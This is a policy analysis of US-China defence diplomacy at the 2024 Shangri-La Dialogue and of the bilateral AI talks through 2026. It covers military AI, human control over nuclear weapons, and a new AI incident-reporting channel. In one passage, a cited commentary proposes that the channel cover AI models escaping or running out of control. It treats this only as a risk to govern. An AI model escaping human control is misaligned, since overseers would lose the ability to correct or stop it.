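Josh Rogin, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked whether military drills were meant to convince the Taiwanese that China wanted peaceful reunification, and whether talking to their elected leaders might work better. Dong replied for more than ten minutes. He argued that Taiwan's status as a Chinese province rested on the Cairo and Potsdam declarations of the 1940s and a 1971 UN resolution. He also accused Taiwan's government of eroding the status quo by rewriting textbooks and strengthening its armed forces. He said China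 would seek peaceful reunification "with the biggest sincerity", but did not explain how the drills would help persuade the Taiwanese. The moderator tried three or four times to hold him to his speaking time, according to Newsgd's *Defining Moments* (2024), a Chinese account that presents Dong's persistence as a virtue.

Lee asked how the audience could trust China when its words and actions were "totally opposite". He cited cyberattacks, the growth of China's nuclear forces and its conduct in the South China Sea, and the audience applauded. According to the IISS account, Dong responded only to the point about the South China Sea. He said that no civilian ship had ever had its freedom of navigation compromised there, and that big powers were stirring up trouble by adding forces to the region. Even if his claim about civilian ships is true of merchant shipping, it leaves out the Philippine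 supply boats that China's coast guard had been blocking and hitting with water cannon.

Bonnie Glaser asked about those incidents and how China would calm the situation at Second Thomas Shoal. Dong answered that China had agreed to let Manila send humanitarian supplies to its men on the grounded ship, and that Manila had broken the agreement by also sending building materials. He compared the South China Sea to city traffic in which some people "simply run into others' homes". He offered no new steps to reduce the danger and warned again that China's tolerance was limited.

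The IISS and Newsgd accounts show that Dong dealt with the South China Sea as well as Taiwan when he answered questions, although the Takshashila commentary says he talked only about Taiwan. Defense News reported that he avoided questions about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

### Do partnerships deter war or divide the region?

The argument for deterrence is that a government may risk using force if it expects to face one weaker neighbour, but the risk looks greater if several armed forces train together and share warning of missile launches. Admiral Paparo argued at the conference that such cooperation makes aggression riskier. Admiral Pierre Vandier, vice chief of France's defence staff, drew a similar lesson from the Cold War, when additional players had complicated an aggressor's plans.

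Supporters can also point out that the partners joined willingly. Bilahari Kausikan, a former Singaporean diplomat, told Hauslohner and Shepherd that Southeast Asians increasingly accepted the United States, often silently, as an "irreplaceable part of the security balance". He attributed this more to "a failure of Chinese policy" than to American success.

Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, made China's case better than Jing or Dong did. In the same session as Paparo, he said that countries that see each other as rivals come to rely on deterrence, and that their reassurances then stop being convincing. An exercise or a missile battery that one side considers defensive can therefore look to the other like preparation for attack. Zhang Chi, of the PLA's National Defense University, told Newsgd that America's small groupings were exclusive, pushed countries into opposing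 camps, and went against the openness that the Southeast Asian association ASEAN favours.

Some speakers from outside China shared these worries. José Ramos-Horta, the president of Timor-Leste, questioned the consequences of the growing US military presence and compared it with NATO's expansion towards Russia. France's armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, whose country is a US ally, said that blocs were not the answer to the region's problems.

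Jing's claim that Washington set out to divide Asia is weak because it does not explain why so many countries wanted closer ties with the United States. The Philippines has its own disputes with China, which was using water cannon against Philippine ships as Manila moved closer to Washington. Cui's argument is harder to dismiss, since mistrust can grow regardless of what either side intends. The network probably makes a deliberate invasion less attractive, but it has done little to stop harassment at sea, where a fatal collision could draw in the United States through its treaty with the Philippines. The dialogue that Austin called a necessity therefore becomes more important as the network grows stronger.

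Most Southeast Asian speakers refused to choose between the two visions. Even Marcos called China's influence a permanent fact and the American presence stabilising. Prabowo Subianto, Indonesia's president-elect, said his country would stay non-aligned. Cambodia's defence minister wanted ASEAN to take the lead, and Thailand's spoke favourably of both Chinese and American economic schemes. Dewi Fortuna Anwar, an Indonesian academic, worried that the two powers' quarrels would leave the region "trampled".

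Wang Dong, a Peking University scholar in the Chinese delegation, noted that no other country's officials had spoken as strongly as Marcos, and concluded that the others preferred a more pragmatic approach. They may also have held back out of caution, since China is ASEAN's largest trading partner.

Ng wanted senior American and Chinese officers to resume visits to each other's countries, noting that the last such visits were in 2015 and 2017. He also wanted coast guards to adopt rules like those that navies already follow when their ships meet unexpectedly. The head of the US Coast Guard made a similar proposal in another session. The navies' rules do not cover coast guards, although coast guard ships had recently collided at Second Thomas Shoal.

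## What part did artificial intelligence play, and what became of the promised talks on its risks?

There is no public evidence that Austin and Dong discussed artificial intelligence when they met on 31 May 2024. Their governments had assigned the subject to diplomats, who had held their first talks on it in Geneva 17 days earlier. There is no public record of a second Geneva round. Washington and Beijing did not announce a new AI dialogue until September 2026, and by then it had become part of their trade negotiations.

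### Did the ministers discuss AI?

The Pentagon did not mention AI in its readout. Wu Qian, the Chinese spokesman, told journalists about the exchanges on Taiwan, the South China Sea, Ukraine and Gaza. Press reports of his briefing do not mention AI either.

The closest subject to artificial intelligence on record is the growth of China's nuclear, space and cyber capabilities. Austin told Dong that this growth concerned the United States, according to the official whom Vergun quoted. US officials named the same three fields when they briefed reporters, and one said it had "continuously been a challenge to engage on those issues", Navy Times reported.

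The three fields are connected because armed forces use satellites to detect missile launches and computer networks to pass on orders, so an attack on either could look like the start of a nuclear war. China's arsenal was also growing quickly. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary by the Singapore-based researcher Manoj Harjani, cites the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' estimate that China had about 500 warheads in January 2024, up from 410 in 2023, compared with 3,708 in the American stockpile. Washington stresses this growth, while Beijing stresses how much smaller its arsenal still is. In July 2024 China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States in protest at arms sales to Taiwan, which made the nuclear part of Austin's complaint even harder to pursue.

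AI was probably not a separate subject of the meeting, and the ministers announced no agreement on it. Its absence from a readout is only weak evidence that it wasn't discussed, because both governments left things out. The Pentagon's readout omitted the exchange on nuclear, space and cyber issues, which the public knows about only because officials described it. Austin or Dong could therefore have mentioned AI in passing. But officials who disclosed those three sensitive subjects had little reason to hide a fourth, and Dong was willing to complain about technology restrictions in public two days later.

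The ministers' exchange on cyber capabilities need not have involved AI. AI can help an attacker find weaknesses in software, but the two countries had been quarrelling over hacking for more than a decade before the meeting. People who assume the ministers discussed AI are probably thinking of the Woodside summit, where the presidents announced AI talks and restored military contacts on the same day.

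### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation to Geneva on 14 May. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Harjani described the participants as mid-level officials and wrote that both countries had "set the bar low" and expected no tangible result.

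The Americans explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of the technology, including by China. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI. They also said in their readout that they had taken "a stern stance" on American restrictions, meaning the export controls that keep the most advanced chips out of China. US officials had said before the meeting that these controls were not negotiable.

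The two governments disagreed about more than the agenda. Washington restricts China's access to chips partly because they could strengthen the PLA. Because Washington withholds the chips while proposing safety talks, Beijing may suspect it of simply protecting its lead. Harjani expected the restrictions to complicate any later round and thought talks on AI could not be separated from the rest of the relationship.

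Separating AI from the military channels did offer some protection, since the quarrel that closed the ministers' channel had not stopped the two presidents from agreeing on AI. They reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons only days before Dong refused to see Austin in Laos in November 2024.

The separation also meant that neither set of talks adequately covered military AI. Diplomats could discuss AI in general, but they do not command the ships, aircraft and missile units that would use it. The officers who do were meeting elsewhere, mainly to discuss unsafe encounters between crews.

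### AI elsewhere at the conference

The conference's public programme included six special sessions, which IISS ran as roundtable discussions, and one covered AI, cyber defence and future warfare.

General Timothy Haugh, head of US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, spoke at the Dialogue about the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that join it make voluntary promises, such as testing military AI properly and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Singapore had joined, but China had not. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a stronger measure, a treaty by 2026 on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

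Governments can agree on a voluntary declaration quickly, and it can cover practical matters such as testing and training. But they can also ignore it without breaking any law, and this one did not include China, America's main rival. A treaty would bind its members, but they would first have to agree on a text, and Harjani noted that UN discussions on autonomous weapons had already dragged on for a decade. He saw some common ground because China and the United States had both supported the 11 guiding principles that came out of those discussions in 2019.

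On the day he met Dong, Austin also promoted military AI with Singapore. He and Ng Eng Hen, Singapore's defence minister, watched officials sign a memorandum on defence innovation, under which the two defence establishments will look for ways to use commercial technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy". The Singapore defence ministry's *United States Secretary of Defense calls on Minister for Defence* (2024) lists defences against drones and technology for maritime security among the planned work. The record shows no discussion of AI's risks with China that day.

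### Why military AI matters in a crisis

Suppose an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat turns towards a US destroyer in the South China Sea. At 30 knots, from three nautical miles away, it would arrive in six minutes. The destroyer's captain radios it and nobody answers. The boat may be under remote control, or its software may have steered it in for a closer look. It may also be malfunctioning or attacking.

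A captain who meets a crewed ship can ask its officers what they intend and assume that they don't want to die in a collision. When a Chinese destroyer cut in front of the *Chung-Hoon* in 2023, the Americans slowed down and both ships sailed on. A captain who meets an uncrewed boat has much less information about what it will do. An American captain may also be more willing to fire on a Chinese boat with nobody aboard, but Beijing could treat its loss as an attack on its navy and retaliate. The same problem would arise if an uncrewed American boat approached a Chinese warship.

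Only the radio is fast enough during those six minutes, and the ministers' telephone link is far too slow. The two militaries' rules for encounters at sea depend on ships signalling each other and on someone replying. Theatre commanders could speak after a collision if both were willing to take the call.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings are the existing channel best suited to this case. Officers there could agree that every uncrewed vessel must relay radio calls to a human operator, identify itself as uncrewed and keep a set distance from warships. The crisis-communications working group could settle which officers should call each other, and how.

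An encounter in December 2016 shows the problem and its limits. A Chinese navy ship picked up a small American ocean glider off the Philippines while the US survey ship that had launched it asked by radio for its return. China gave it back five days later. The glider was slow and unarmed, and the survey ship was close by, so nobody had to guess within minutes whether it was attacking.

Even with better communication, a government that had deliberately sent an uncrewed boat could call its approach a malfunction, and the other side could not quickly check. Neither military is likely to explain in detail how its software makes decisions, because an opponent could exploit the answer. China's older complaint, that safety measures embolden American forces, also applies. Rules agreed in advance would still help, because a captain who knows how an uncrewed boat should behave can recognise sooner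 when something is wrong.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Six months earlier, Harjani had proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a priority for future talks. In the same month as the Geneva talks, a State Department official had urged China to match the commitment to human control that the United States had made in 2022.

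The Lima statement is narrower than the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents mentioned only the decision itself.

The difference matters because leaders decide based on what others report. If an AI system wrongly identifies a missile attack and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, but the false warning has largely shaped it. The statement did not cover early warning, the choice of targets or intelligence analysis. It also set no rules for conventional weapons, such as the patrol boat, and included no way to check whether either country complied.

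China had not joined the United States in making this promise before, and despite speculation, the two had reached no such agreement at Woodside. Sceptics can fairly call the promise easy, since neither leader had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine, but it gave officials a principle from which to negotiate details. They had little time to do so, because Trump took office two months later. Harjani had warned in 2024 that a new Trump administration might suspend the AI talks.

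In 2025, China set out its wider position on military AI in *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a submission requested by the UN General Assembly. It said that humans must bear final responsibility and control "relevant weapon systems". It asked all countries, especially major powers, to avoid misjudgement and an arms race, and not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage". It also proposed systems for testing and grading risks.

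Much of this is compatible with the American declaration, which China has not joined. But the submission does not define human control, mention nuclear weapons, or call for a ban on autonomous weapons. The passage on military advantage is the hardest to reconcile with American policy, because successive US administrations have openly tried to stay ahead of China in AI.

### The new dialogue of 2026

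AI returned to the official agenda through trade talks. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to create a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". AI and military technology appeared to fall outside the board's scope, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Four months later, negotiators discussed AI at the eighth round of the countries' broader trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under those consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

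Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He told Trump that the two countries could continue talking about AI and jointly prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese readout described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). The governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

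The two governments even used different names for the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Nothing in the Chinese text indicates such an agreement.

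The incident channel is the most practical new step, but its scope is unclear. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested it should cover events such as a model escaping or running out of control. The two sides still had to agree on a definition of "major risk", which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side failed to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still not public two weeks before the end of November who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

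A channel designed for AI models that escape human control might not cover the patrol boat. The presidents dealt with military emergencies separately. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and prevention between the two armed forces. AI and military communications therefore remained separate, as they had been at Woodside, and an accident involving an AI-controlled weapon could fall under either arrangement. Unless the two governments decide which one applies, officials could lose time finding the right counterpart.

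*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency arises. Wei's refusal to take Austin's call in February 2023, even though the hotline worked, supports this view.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main American spokesman on the dialogue. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump had been more guarded in September, when he said he was reluctant to add safeguards that might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

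Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which would extend the 2024 principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported two descriptions of the agreement from the same television interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

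The first version would be a drastic change. Some ships' guns can already detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The second version would not cover such weapons. It probably would not cover the patrol boat either, since one boat approaching one destroyer is hardly a major operation, even though it could start a serious crisis.

The dispute over chips that had strained the Geneva talks also continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, but said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Running the dialogue alongside trade talks gives it regular attention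 from senior officials, but it also exposes the dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips and leaves it to people who do not command armed forces.

It is unclear whether officials held the round of talks promised for November. Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* on 24 November 2026 with a caption that still described the next round as set for that month. Abiri wanted the two governments' next discussion to cover what developers must do before releasing a system.
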